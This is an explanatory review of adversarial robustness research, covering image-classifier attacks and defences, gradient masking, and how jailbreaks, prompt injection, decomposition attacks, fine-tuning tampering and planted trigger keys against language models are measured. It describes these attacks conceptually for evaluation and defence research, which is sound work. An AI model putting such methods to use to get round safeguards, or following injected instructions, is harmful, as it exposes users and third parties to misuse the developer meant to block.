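# Open problems in AI robustness research: adversarial defences and how they are evaluated

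## Adversarial inputs and how robustness is measured

Adversarial robustness is the ability of an AI system to behave as intended when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Such inputs are called adversarial, and a defence is anything a developer adds or changes to stop them from working. Most research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of labels, and large language models, which produce text and increasingly act as agents that browse the web or run code for a user. In *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) put the number of papers on adversarial robustness at more than 3,000 and said it was often unclear which defences improved robustness and which only made the usual attacks fail.

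### A panda and a phishing page

The best-known adversarial image is an altered photograph of a panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The researchers added faint noise computed from GoogLeNet, Google's image classifier. GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3% (figures reproduced in a radiology review, *Convolutional neural networks*). A person sees no difference between the two images. The noise changed no value in the image by more than 0.007 on the network's numerical scale, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

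Goodfellow and colleagues explained how tiny changes to an input can have a large effect on a network's output. A network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products. If an image has n values and the weights have an average size of m, an attacker who changes every value by ε, in the direction set by the sign of its weight, shifts the total by εmn. The change to each value stays invisible however large the image is, but the shift grows with n. For 150,000 values and a change of 0.007, it is about 1,050 times the average weight. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, and training on it helps little. Networks that the team trained on handwritten digits with random noise added still misread 86% to 90% of adversarial digits. This may not be the whole explanation. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* that work on language-model robustness is making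 no progress, write that the field has struggled to fully understand why these weaknesses exist.

Attackers use words to manipulate language models. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a language model to produce what its developer forbids. For example, a chatbot trained to refuse to help build a phishing website, a fake page that collects passwords, may comply when the user rewrites the request, perhaps as part of a story. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy (2026) tested five families of request, from plain asking to disguised text, on seven downloadable models. No family was the most effective against all seven.

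The attacker may be someone other than the user. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a language model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against its user's intent. An assistant asked to summarise a page might instead forward its user's private mail. The risk grows with what the model can do, so it is greatest for agents.

### The attacker's problem as a formula

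For a classifier, the attacker's task has an exact statement. Let x be an image, written as a list of numbers, let y be its correct label and f the classifier, and let L be the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the right answer. The attacker looks for the change d that solves

$$\max_{\|d\|\le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x+d),\,y\big).$$

The limit ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the test allows. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, averaged this worst-case loss over the whole distribution of images and treated the average as the quantity a developer should make small. (Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs, is an attempt to do that.)

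The bars around d stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of a change. Two norms dominate the literature:

$$\|d\|_\infty=\max_i |d_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|d\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i d_i^2}.$$

The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, and the l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. An 8-bit image stores each colour value of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, which testers rescale to run from 0 to 1. An l-infinity budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker move every colour value in the image by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. Croce and colleagues use that budget for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. Their l2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which limits the combined change across all 3,072 values in an image (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). An attacker could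 use the whole budget to move one value through half its range, or spread it evenly and move each value by a little over two levels.

Robustness evaluations take the maximum rather than an average over random changes, which would need much less computation, because random testing can miss rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has less than a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, and would probably report that the system never fails. An attacker who searches for the failure may find it at once.

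The norm only approximates the real requirement, which is that a person would still give the altered image the same label. An attacker outside the laboratory could rotate a picture or change its colours. Carlini and colleagues accept that robustness within a norm does not imply robustness in more realistic settings, but they think a system that isn't robust within a norm will almost certainly fail in those settings too.

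Language models have no budget of this kind in common use. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines robustness for them more generally, as

$$1-\sup_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\text{Risk}(a,f),$$

that is, one minus the risk under the worst attack a in a set 𝒜 of admissible attacks. The formula is the same idea with the image-specific parts removed, and it shifts all the difficulty onto two choices, which attacks belong in 𝒜 and what counts as risk.

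### Who the attacker is

A threat model settles those choices by specifying the attacker's goals, knowledge, permitted changes and resources. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy published by the US standards agency NIST, classifies attacks by much the same properties, and also by the type of AI system and the stage of its life cycle at which the attack takes place.

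An attacker's goal can be quite narrow. The developer of a malware detector, for example, may care a great deal about malicious files that pass as harmless and hardly at all about harmless files flagged as malicious. Carlini and colleagues insist on a written threat model even when security is not the motive. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

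An attacker's knowledge of a model can range from white-box to black-box access. With white-box access, the attacker can see the model's weights, as well as the gradients that show how each small change to the input would raise or lower the loss. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Even for black-box settings, Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle from nineteenth-century cryptography, which holds that a system may keep a replaceable key secret but should not depend on the secrecy of its design. A defence that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack, but one that withstands every black-box attack may still fail against a white-box attack.

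Tests also differ in whether the attacker responds to the defence. A static test replays a fixed set of known attacks, while an adaptive test uses attacks designed or optimised against the particular defence being tested. A defence that scores perfectly on a static test can fail an adaptive one completely. For example, a filter that blocks all hundred jailbreaks on a public list gets a perfect score on a static test made from that list, but the score doesn't show whether the filter would block any other jailbreak. Carlini and colleagues wrote that evaluation against non-adaptive attacks is "of very limited utility".

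### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly after the attacker has changed them within the budget. Suppose a classifier labels 940 of 1,000 test images correctly before an attack and 600 after it. Its ordinary accuracy is 94% and its robust accuracy is 60%. The 60 images it mislabelled before the attack also count as errors in robust accuracy, because the attacker can leave them unchanged.

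The attack success rate for the same test depends on which images are counted. In a test of 1,000 images, the model classified 940 correctly before the attack, and the attack turned 340 of those into errors. The success rate is 36% of the 940 images, 34% of all 1,000, or 40% if it also includes the 60 images the model had already misclassified.

The 60% is also a ceiling. Strictly, an image counts as robust only if the classifier is right for every possible change within the budget, and Croce and colleagues note that computing this exactly is intractable in general, even for very small networks. Testers run attacks and count the failures they find. When an attack fails on an image, either no adversarial input exists within the budget or the attack missed it, and the result looks the same. Suppose a second attack leaves 620 of the thousand correct. It is the weaker of the two, but if it breaks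 40 images that survived the first attack, only 560 withstand both, and the robust accuracy drops to 56%. (Mathematical proofs approach from the other side and give a floor, often a low one.)

AutoAttack, the standard test behind *RobustBench*, applies this logic. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images the earlier ones failed to break. When Croce and colleagues published their ranking, the top CIFAR-10 entry, a model from March 2021, had 92.23% ordinary accuracy and 66.58% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. An additional attack by the model's developers lowered robust accuracy only to 66.56%, which is reassuring about the attacks that were run but not about others.

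For language models the usual measure is the attack success rate, and its definition is looser still. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name suggests a share of attacks, while published figures usually give a share of goals, a goal being one forbidden request. The difference matters because a tester can try many times for each goal and count it as met if any try works. If a single try succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent tries succeeds with probability

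$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

An attack's success rate is almost impossible to interpret without the number of tries. An attack that succeeds on 1% of independent tries has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392. The figure of 392 comes from an earlier paper that reported an 89% success rate for its new method and 31% for a rival on Llama 2, a model from 2023. The new method had 392 responses per request to choose from, while the rival had one. Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 supposedly harmful requests to a smaller Llama 2 model, with no jailbreak, and drew 50 responses to each at a high randomness setting. They got at least one successful response for 83% of the requests, whereas the study that had compiled the requests reported 31% with one response each.

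### From an attack to a claim

A claim of the form "this defence works" rests on five steps.

1. Define the attack. The tester writes down the threat model, including the budget, before any result comes in.

2. Search for it. With white-box access to a classifier, the tester can follow the gradient uphill, and this works well. Mądry and colleagues started such searches from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as a sign that other gradient-based searches would do little better. Text does not vary smoothly the way pixel values do, and Rando and colleagues report that gradients help much less there and that people still find many of the best attacks by hand.

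3. Judge the outcome. For a classifier the tester compares two labels. For a language model a person or another program has to decide whether a piece of text is harmful. Niloy scored two generations of Llama 3 with a rule-based judge and got success rates of 16.8% and 40.8%, an apparent collapse in safety from one version to the next. A second judge, which assessed the content of the answers, gave 17.2% and 18.4%.

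4. Compare with the undefended system. The 60% in the made-up test would be a large gain if the same classifier without the defence scored zero, and a gain of only two percentage points if it scored 58%. The comparison has to include ordinary performance as well, because a language model that refuses every request is perfectly safe and of no use to anyone.

5. Infer what happens in use. Test results describe the inputs in the test. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the step beyond them to a clinical trial, where survival among the participants is an observation and the superiority of the drug is an inference about other patients. It is often a long step: Niloy compared four defences on 20 prompts and two models.

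Errors at these steps can bias the result in either direction. A weak search for adversarial inputs makes a defence look better than it is, while a judge that labels harmless answers as harmful makes it look worse. These errors can partly cancel, so a plausible final number is poor evidence that each step was done well.

### What recent reviews call unresolved

The fullest recent assessment of the field is *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), written with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It reports that human experts and attack algorithms can still consistently circumvent the safeguards of the most advanced AI systems, and it cites a competition whose entrants found over 60,000 exploits against 19 systems in commercial use. That figure counts only successful attacks, so it shows that weaknesses are plentiful but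 does not give a success rate. The report also finds that developers' work has greatly increased the effort an attacker needs. These findings are consistent if the threat model includes effort. A casual attacker with only an hour may now fail, but worst-case robustness has barely improved if a determined expert still succeeds eventually. Other reviews are similarly mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes progress on worst-case robustness as slow and attackers as still succeeding at a high rate, while a November 2025 update in the same series, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), records falling success rates for prompt injection.

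Researchers have not settled how to close the gap. Casper and Mindermann call adversarial training against a diverse set of attacks "a standard but flawed defense" and think that both larger scale and new algorithms may be necessary. They see a similar weakness in testing. Red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults, reliably finds vulnerabilities but sometimes misses others, and it relies on a mixture of automated and manual attacks that nobody has yet made systematic. Testing is hardest when several AI agents interact, because failures then tend to emerge unexpectedly and are hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

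## Defining what a defence must withstand

A tester can only check a defence against attacks that someone has specified. For image classifiers, most researchers have used the same specification: the attacker receives a randomly chosen image, may change it by at most ε, and wins if the classifier then gets the label wrong. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found well over fifty defence papers that used this specification, and almost none that discussed a real attacker at length. Researchers have no shared specification for language models and disagree about whether one is needed.

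### Why researchers chose small perturbations

Ian Goodfellow, who helped set the rules in 2014 and co-wrote the 2018 critique, intended them as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would carry over to harder problems. Evaluation is easy because a small enough change to a picture can't alter what it shows. Every image close enough to the original therefore has the same label, so a program can check the classifier's answers without a person looking at each image.

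A fixed budget also determines what refutes a claim. If developers claim robustness up to an l2 distance of 1.5, Carlini and colleagues hold that an attacker must stay within that distance to break the defence. Other kinds of attack may be well worth publishing, but they do not refute the developers' claim.

Croce and colleagues call robustness to small perturbations "necessary but not sufficient". The argument for "necessary" is that a real attacker can make every small change and many larger ones, so a classifier that withstands the attacker must also withstand the small changes. This argument fails when the attacker cannot make every small change. Someone who puts stickers on a road sign cannot control individual pixels in a car's camera image, so a classifier could resist anything that person does to the sign and still be fooled by small changes to individual pixels. Mangal, Leino and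 colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, report that critics consider the small-perturbation requirement both too strong, for this reason, and too weak, because real attackers do not keep to small changes.

Gilmer and colleagues concentrated on attackers who make large changes. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match can crop the picture or add a border to get past a copyright filter, because viewers will tolerate it. A spammer can write any message that still carries the advertisement, and a thief can show anything at all to a stolen phone's face-recognition camera. The team looked for a real system whose attacker had to make undetectable changes, and found none. In the most popular example in the literature, an attacker subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it, but the attacker could more easily knock the sign over.

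Gilmer and colleagues also tested the best defence then available for handwritten digits, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Many researchers had tried and failed to break it within its l-infinity budget of 0.3. Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background pixels, by any amount, and left the digit legible. Robust accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle, fooled the network after a median of six tries and required no knowledge of it. Both attacks went far outside the budget, so neither refutes the original claim, but they show how little that claim covers.

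Some defences may even make a system less secure. Many of those in the survey raised the error rate on unaltered images, which helps an attacker who simply submits ordinary images until one fails. (Goodfellow dissented on this point within the paper. For security, he thought, it also matters how easily an attacker can find an error and repeat it.)

Mangal and colleagues defend the small-perturbation problem partly because they doubt that anyone can formalise a broader one. Nobody can write down exactly when two pictures mean the same thing to a person. A second neural network could judge the similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. Mangal and colleagues add that the mathematics applies more widely than critics allow. For rotated images, a researcher can bound the angle instead of the pixel values. That helps with changes somebody has thought of, but Gilmer and colleagues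 were more worried about changes nobody has anticipated. They suggested keeping some families of harmless-looking changes out of training to test how well a defence works against them.

### What language models take away

For images, the perturbation budget ε limits how much an attacker can change the input, so that the correct label stays the same. If an attacker turned a photograph of a cat into one of a dog, the classifier should change its label. With jailbreaks, the developer wants no harmful output whatever the user types, so an attack counts however much it changes the original prompt, and there is no natural value for ε.

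"Harmful" has no formal definition either. A user who asks a chatbot to repeat a harmful passage gets a harmful output but learns nothing and exposes no interesting weakness. Rando and colleagues point out that people without expert knowledge struggle to judge potentially harmful outputs, for example whether instructions for a bomb would work. Most studies use another language model as the judge, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) argues that these judges do not measure robustness reliably.

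Attackers can now also alter the model itself. Researchers had little reason to study this threat for image classifiers, because an attacker who could retrain a classifier would simply make it inaccurate. The threat is real for language models with downloadable weights, because an attacker can retrain one to answer questions it was trained to refuse and need not care if it gets worse at everything else.

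Rando and colleagues conclude that problems in this field have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. They break this down into seven difficulties and mark which ones affect each of six research areas. The areas are jailbreaks, prompt injection, resistance to fine-tuning (further training by an attacker), poisoning (an attacker planting material in the training data), membership inference (working out whether a model was trained on a given text) and unlearning (removing knowledge from a trained model).

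| Difficulty | Jailbreaks | Prompt injection | Fine-tuning | Poisoning | Membership inference | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define: what counts as success | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Define: limits on the attack | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | yes |
| Define: where one data point ends | – | – | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Solve: search for attacks | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | yes |
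| Solve: principled defences | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | yes |
| Evaluate: harm and usefulness | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | yes |
| Evaluate: reproducible results | yes | yes | – | yes | yes | – |

The table leaves out many differences of degree. For example, jailbreaks and prompt injection have identical columns, but one is harder to define than the other.

Most of the other difficulties with jailbreaks arise because harm has not been defined. An automated search for jailbreaks needs a number to increase, and there is no such number for harm. Researchers use a measurable substitute, such as the probability that the model starts its answer by agreeing, but Rando and colleagues describe the resulting search as close to random. Testers therefore cannot produce the worst case on demand, and developers cannot train against it.

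A prompt injection often has a clear goal, so success seems easy to define. If the attacker wants an assistant to send an email, the tester can check whether the email was sent. Building a realistic test setting is harder, because it needs working tools and tasks that take several steps. Many studies instead simulate the tools and rely on a judge to decide whether the attack succeeded. Attacks are also hard to refine, because the model may call several tools in a row and the researcher often cannot see the intermediate outputs. Defences are mostly trained on known attacks.

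Developers of models meant to resist fine-tuning must defend against a strictly more powerful attacker, who can change the weights as well as the input. Rando and colleagues note that the space of possible weight changes often has about 1,000 times as many dimensions as the input, and that testers have many more settings to get wrong. They do not mark reproducibility as a clear problem here, presumably because everyone can download the same weights. Even so, *TamperBench* (2026), which ran nine tampering attacks on 21 downloadable models, found that earlier studies differed in their attacks, threat models and measures. A threat model that mentions only fine-tuning can also be too narrow, because it leaves out attacks that involve no training but are available to anyone who holds the weights. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that safeguards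 which leave harmful knowledge in the model remain vulnerable to these simpler attacks.

Some of the disorder in robustness evaluation comes from bugs in attack code. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for robustness research, fixed bugs in existing attack code, and measured attack success rose by up to 28%.

### Has the field moved on to the right problem?

One of the four opposing views that Rando and colleagues discuss is that the field left toy problems behind on purpose. In this view, researchers could have limited jailbreaks to a prefix of fixed length or a few edits in a sentence, but chose to study real attackers instead. Rando and colleagues agree that demonstrating a real vulnerability is valuable when the harm is clear, even if nobody can quantify it. For scientific understanding, they prefer narrow, formal problems, and they argue that a field that cannot make progress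 on those is unlikely to make progress on vaguer ones. Their argument is a good reason to expect the full problem to be hard, but a weaker reason to work on the narrow one, since Gilmer and colleagues had already observed that the best solutions for small perturbations did not seem to carry over to other threat models.

Jailbreaks can also be seen as a simpler problem than attacks on image classifiers, because a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs, such as instructions for making explosives, in every context. The right answer for a classifier depends on the picture, since it has to label guacamole "guacamole" but never give that label to a cat. Rando and colleagues respond that the same knowledge can be expressed in many forms, and that a user can split a harmful request into harmless parts.

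The split request is a good test of this view, because the developer's ban can hold perfectly while the attacker still succeeds. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, distinguish two kinds of attacker. A "security adversary" wins if the model produces an output from a forbidden set. An "inferential adversary" wins by learning something, from any number of permitted answers. To measure the learning, they take the probability p that the attacker assigns to the correct answer of a forbidden question before the exchange, and the probability p′ afterwards, and define the leakage as

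$$p'\,\log\frac{p'}{p}.$$

The leakage measure multiplies the logarithm of the ratio between the final and initial probabilities by the final probability, so useful knowledge counts for more than trivia. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, but with natural logarithms the leakage is 1.98 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. In an experiment using this measure, a small attacking model questioned a larger model protected by input and output filters. On hazardous biology questions, splitting requests into smaller questions leaked 0.95 on average, compared with 0.43 for an established jailbreak method, and the filters flagged the split requests less often. With the same attacking model, the difference in leakage on chemistry questions could have been due to chance.

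Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, repeated the comparison on models with stronger safeguards. They wrote fifty multiple-choice biology questions that well-guarded models refused and weak models usually got wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5, released that year, answered 1.3% correctly when asked directly and 18.7% under the most successful jailbreak. When the attacker split the questions and a weak model assembled the answers, 45% to 51% were correct, depending on the version of the attack. The fair baseline for this last figure is the weak model's score on its own, rather than 1.3%, because a weak model that never refuses will sometimes guess right. That score was about the same as random guessing, and the split requests raised it well above that level.

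A ban on specific outputs is simple only where a single output is the harm, as with a slur or a leaked password, because no list of outputs can capture harmful knowledge. Developers cannot easily fix the definition by capping leakage, since Glukhov and colleagues proved that a cap also limits what honest users can learn from the model. Watching for suspicious combinations of requests is also limited. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved that a service cannot tell from the requests alone whether its answers to seemingly unrelated users go to the same person or group.

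A third group thinks layers of safeguards may suffice even if no single layer is robust. Rando and colleagues accept that layers protect users, but object that outsiders cannot properly test complicated and secret systems. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) gives a further reason for caution about filters, proving that for some language models no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof does not establish whether any model now in use is one of them.

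Brown and colleagues' figures only partly support the view that newer models are plainly harder to attack. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly answered 42% of their questions when asked directly, 71% under the best jailbreak and 74% under the improved splitting method. GPT-5, from 2025, was more resistant on all three measures, but its rate was 52 percentage points lower under jailbreaks and only 23 points lower under splitting. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, also from 2025, answered 65% when asked directly, more than GPT-4o did. Rando and colleagues argue that average resistance has improved while the worst case has barely improved, and that poor evaluation makes even this hard to establish. Their point about the worst case is the stronger one, because GPT-5's weaker resistance to splitting shows how much an evaluation can miss when its threat model includes only known jailbreaks.

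### A smaller problem with a checkable answer

In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) independently reached a similar diagnosis and put more effort into a remedy. They think researchers have conflated two questions: what a model ought to refuse, and whether an attacker can change its behaviour. For instance, some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a robustness failure, though certain models will do it without any attack because their developers never trained them not to.

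They propose studying the second question alone. A dataset could cover one narrow behaviour, such as using slurs, which a program can detect without a judge. They also suggest that academics work on open models with shared code and public rankings, and spend less effort breaking the newest commercial system, which may change before anyone can repeat the result. Their most concrete suggestion is a model trained to withhold a secret key unless the input contains a hidden trigger.

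Combining the key with a limit on edits gives a test that is almost as well defined as the one for images. Take a fixed request of n tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads, and let the attacker replace at most k of them from a vocabulary of V. Switch off the model's randomness, and count the attack as successful only if the output contains the exact key. In the terms of *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, this fixes both the set of admissible attacks and the risk, which is either 0 or 1. The number of inputs to consider is

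$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}(V-1)^j.$$

For a request of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, replacing one token gives about a million possible inputs. At 1,000 a second, a tester could try them all in 17 minutes and know for certain whether any of them releases the key. Replacing two tokens gives about 475 billion, which would take 15 years to try. For k = 2 or more, the tester has to rely on a search that might miss an input that releases the key.

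If a tester plants a trigger within the permitted edits, a successful input is certain to exist, so a search that finds nothing has failed. Image researchers have long had a similar check, because an attack with an unlimited budget should defeat any classifier, and if it doesn't, something is wrong with the attack. Schwinn and colleagues note that this check does not work for language models, where automated attacks often fail even with no limit and no added defence. A search that finds the planted trigger could still miss natural weaknesses, which may be harder to reach. But researchers could use planted triggers to rank search methods without arguing about what counts as harm, then use the better methods in realistic tests.

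A defence's success would mean less. At k = 1, it would establish only that no single replacement in these requests releases this key, whereas real attackers have no limit on their edits. A filter that blocked the exact string would get a perfect score, even if the model gave the key away in a slightly different form. Because the key is a single string, the test also misses how dangerous knowledge can leak in pieces that each look harmless.

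Failure on a small test would be more informative than success, though not conclusive. The argument that such a test is "necessary" is stronger for chatbots than for road signs, because a chatbot's user controls every token of their input. The argument is weaker for outputs, because keeping a key secret and refusing harmful requests are separate skills, and a developer may have trained a model well in only one of them.

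Schwinn and colleagues also give the case against their own proposal. Attackers face whole systems with filters and account monitoring, which a test of the model alone leaves out. Leaving out filters also ignores an advantage that defenders have gained, because filters that read the meaning of a request or an answer have worked well against harmful requests, whereas detectors for faint noise in images mostly failed. Simple rewordings got past most leading models of 2024, and these were found by people studying the real problem rather than by automated attacks. Models also improve so quickly that results on small ones may soon be out of date.

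They answer that narrow tests should complement realistic ones, and that not every paper needs to address the whole problem. Rando and colleagues ask only that each paper state whether it studies a real vulnerability or a scientific question, much as Gilmer and colleagues did in 2018. Doing so would settle most of the dispute about what researchers should work on. A developer deciding whether to release a model still needs to know how much weight to give either kind of result. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls for clearer guidance on how evidence about robustness should affect whether to accept a risk.

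## Why image-classifier defences scored too high

Researchers working on image classifiers had agreed on a budget, a norm and a label to check, but they still published robustness figures that were far too high. This was usually because their search for adversarial inputs was too weak. A team would run a standard attack on its own defence, see the attack fail on half the images and report a robust accuracy of 50%. Another team would then write a better attack that succeeded on nearly all the images.

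### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, which Mądry and colleagues used in 2017. It searches for the change to the image that raises the classifier's loss the most within the budget. With an l-infinity budget of ε, it works as follows.

1. Pick a random starting point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for each colour value.
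3. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Project the result back into the budget: any value now more than ε from the original returns to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, then restart from a new random point. The attack succeeds if any point along the way gets the wrong label.

Steps 2 to 4 fit in one line:

$$x_{i+1}=\text{Proj}\big(x_i+\alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla L(x_i,y))\big).$$

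Take a colour value of 100, a budget of 8 levels and a step of 2. The value may range from 92 to 108. If it stands at 107 and the gradient is positive, the step takes it to 109 and the projection brings it back to 108. (Despite its name, the attack climbs the loss.)

An attack's settings can determine how robust a defence appears. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, retested, without modification, a group of networks trained to differ from one another. The developers had reported 48.4% robust accuracy at an l-infinity budget of 0.01. Their attack took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so if it began at the original image, it could reach the edge of the budget only by never changing direction. Tripling the step size cut robust accuracy to 26%. With 50 steps it fell to 20%, with 250 steps to 10%, and with three attempts per image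 to 7%. The team then added a different kind of attack, which starts from a heavily altered image and works back towards the original, and repeated it until robust accuracy reached 0%.

### When the gradient rounds to zero

More attack steps don't help if the gradient carries no information. In gradient masking, a defence makes its gradients useless to an attack, but the adversarial inputs still exist. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows about the masking can often recover the missing information, for example by querying the model or using a different loss.

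Ordinary rounding can cause it. Suppose a classifier computes a raw score z, called a logit, and answers "cat" if z is positive and "dog" if it is negative. A sigmoid function turns the logit into a probability:

$$\sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad \sigma'(z)=\sigma(z)\,\big(1-\sigma(z)\big).$$

At a logit of 40, the probability of "cat" is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ below 1. Single precision, a common 32-bit number format, has no value between roughly 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸ and 1, so the computer stores exactly 1. The computed derivative is then 1 × (1 − 1) = 0. The gradient for every colour value is a multiple of this derivative, so every gradient is zero and the attack never changes the image, even after a thousand steps. The tester then records the image as robust.

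The image may be easy to break all the same. If the logit is a weighted sum of 3,072 colour values and the weights average 0.5 in size, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift the logit by

$$\tfrac{8}{255}\times 3{,}072\times 0.5\approx 48.$$

That takes it from 40 to −8 and turns the cat into a dog, provided no colour value hits the end of its range.

Dividing the logit z by 40 before the sigmoid makes the attack work again. A logit of 40 becomes 1, where the sigmoid is 0.73 and its derivative is 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.20. The derivative with respect to the original logit is only about 0.005, but the attack uses only the sign. The classifier gives the same answer to every image as before, because z/40 is positive exactly when z is, yet its measured robust accuracy drops.

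Tramèr and colleagues found similar problems in published defences. One defence produced logits near 0 for its top class and near −200 for the others. When they divided the logits by a large constant, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 24% to 18%, and a loss that matched how the defence chose its answer reduced it to under 0.5%. Another defence combined several networks like an error-correcting code. Its implementation applied a sigmoid and then a logarithm, and the attack's loss needed another logarithm, which made the calculation very unstable. After they removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and changed the loss, robust accuracy fell from the reported 57% to below 20%. Restarts and other routine improvements to the attack reduced it to below 5%.

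The evidence offered that the error-correcting defence had sound gradients was that its accuracy fell steeply as the attack budget grew. But accuracy was still almost 40% at a budget of 0.5. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, that budget lets an attacker turn every image into the same flat grey. A classifier must give identical images the same label, so with ten equally common classes it can't be right more than about 10% of the time. The attack must therefore have missed adversarial examples that existed for about 30% of the images.

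Rounding is only one cause of masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either through numerical error or because the defence contains an operation with no useful slope.
- Stochastic gradients vary from one run to the next, because the defence randomises the image or the network.
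- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, as when a defence runs a network over and over to clean up an image.

The team got past all of them by replacing an operation that has no gradient with a smooth approximation, averaging the gradient over many random draws, or rewriting the problem to avoid the long computation.

Athalye and colleagues also list signs of masking that a reader can look for in published results. A one-step attack may do better than one with many steps, or a black-box attack better than a white-box one. Random sampling may find adversarial inputs where the gradient search found none. A much larger budget may hardly raise the success rate. None of this should happen when the gradient search works, although masking can occur without any of these signs. One defence, thermometer encoding, had 80% robust accuracy under its developers' white-box attack,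 but their own paper also reported 67% on adversarial images made for a different network.

### The retests of 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, under each paper's own threat model.

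PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean up an image before classifying it, fell from 46% to 9% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. A set of image transformations, including compression and rebuilding the picture from clean patches, fell from over 60% to 0% on ImageNet. A third defence resized and padded each image at random. Its developers reported that, under their strongest attack, it still correctly classified 32.8% of the images it normally got right, and they dismissed a search over more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran such a search, and the defence classified none of the images correctly. They also argue that a defence gains no robustness by making an attack take ten seconds instead of one. They only partly broke Defense-GAN, which kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits.

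The two defences without masked gradients both used adversarial training, and the team could not push their accuracy below the claimed levels. The version by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

Evaluation practice then improved. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They selected thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and broke all of them, though most had already been tested with adaptive attacks. One detector's developers had claimed that it caught 71.4% of adversarial images. Under the new attack, its detection rate was 0%, so it raised fewer alarms on adversarial images than on ordinary ones.

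Several of the defences in the two studies added a new component to adversarial training. Four of them, all tested on CIFAR-10 at about 8/255, show how little the component contributed:

| Component added to adversarial training | Robust accuracy, original test | Robust accuracy, retest | Adversarial training alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding: colour values become rows of 0s and 1s | 80% | 30% | 47% |
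| k-winners-take-all: each layer keeps only its largest signals | 50.0% | 0.16% | over 40% |
| ME-Net: deletes random pixels and rebuilds the image | 50% | 32% | over 40% |
| Mixup inference: blends the image with others and averages the answers | about 57% | 43.9% | 42.5% |

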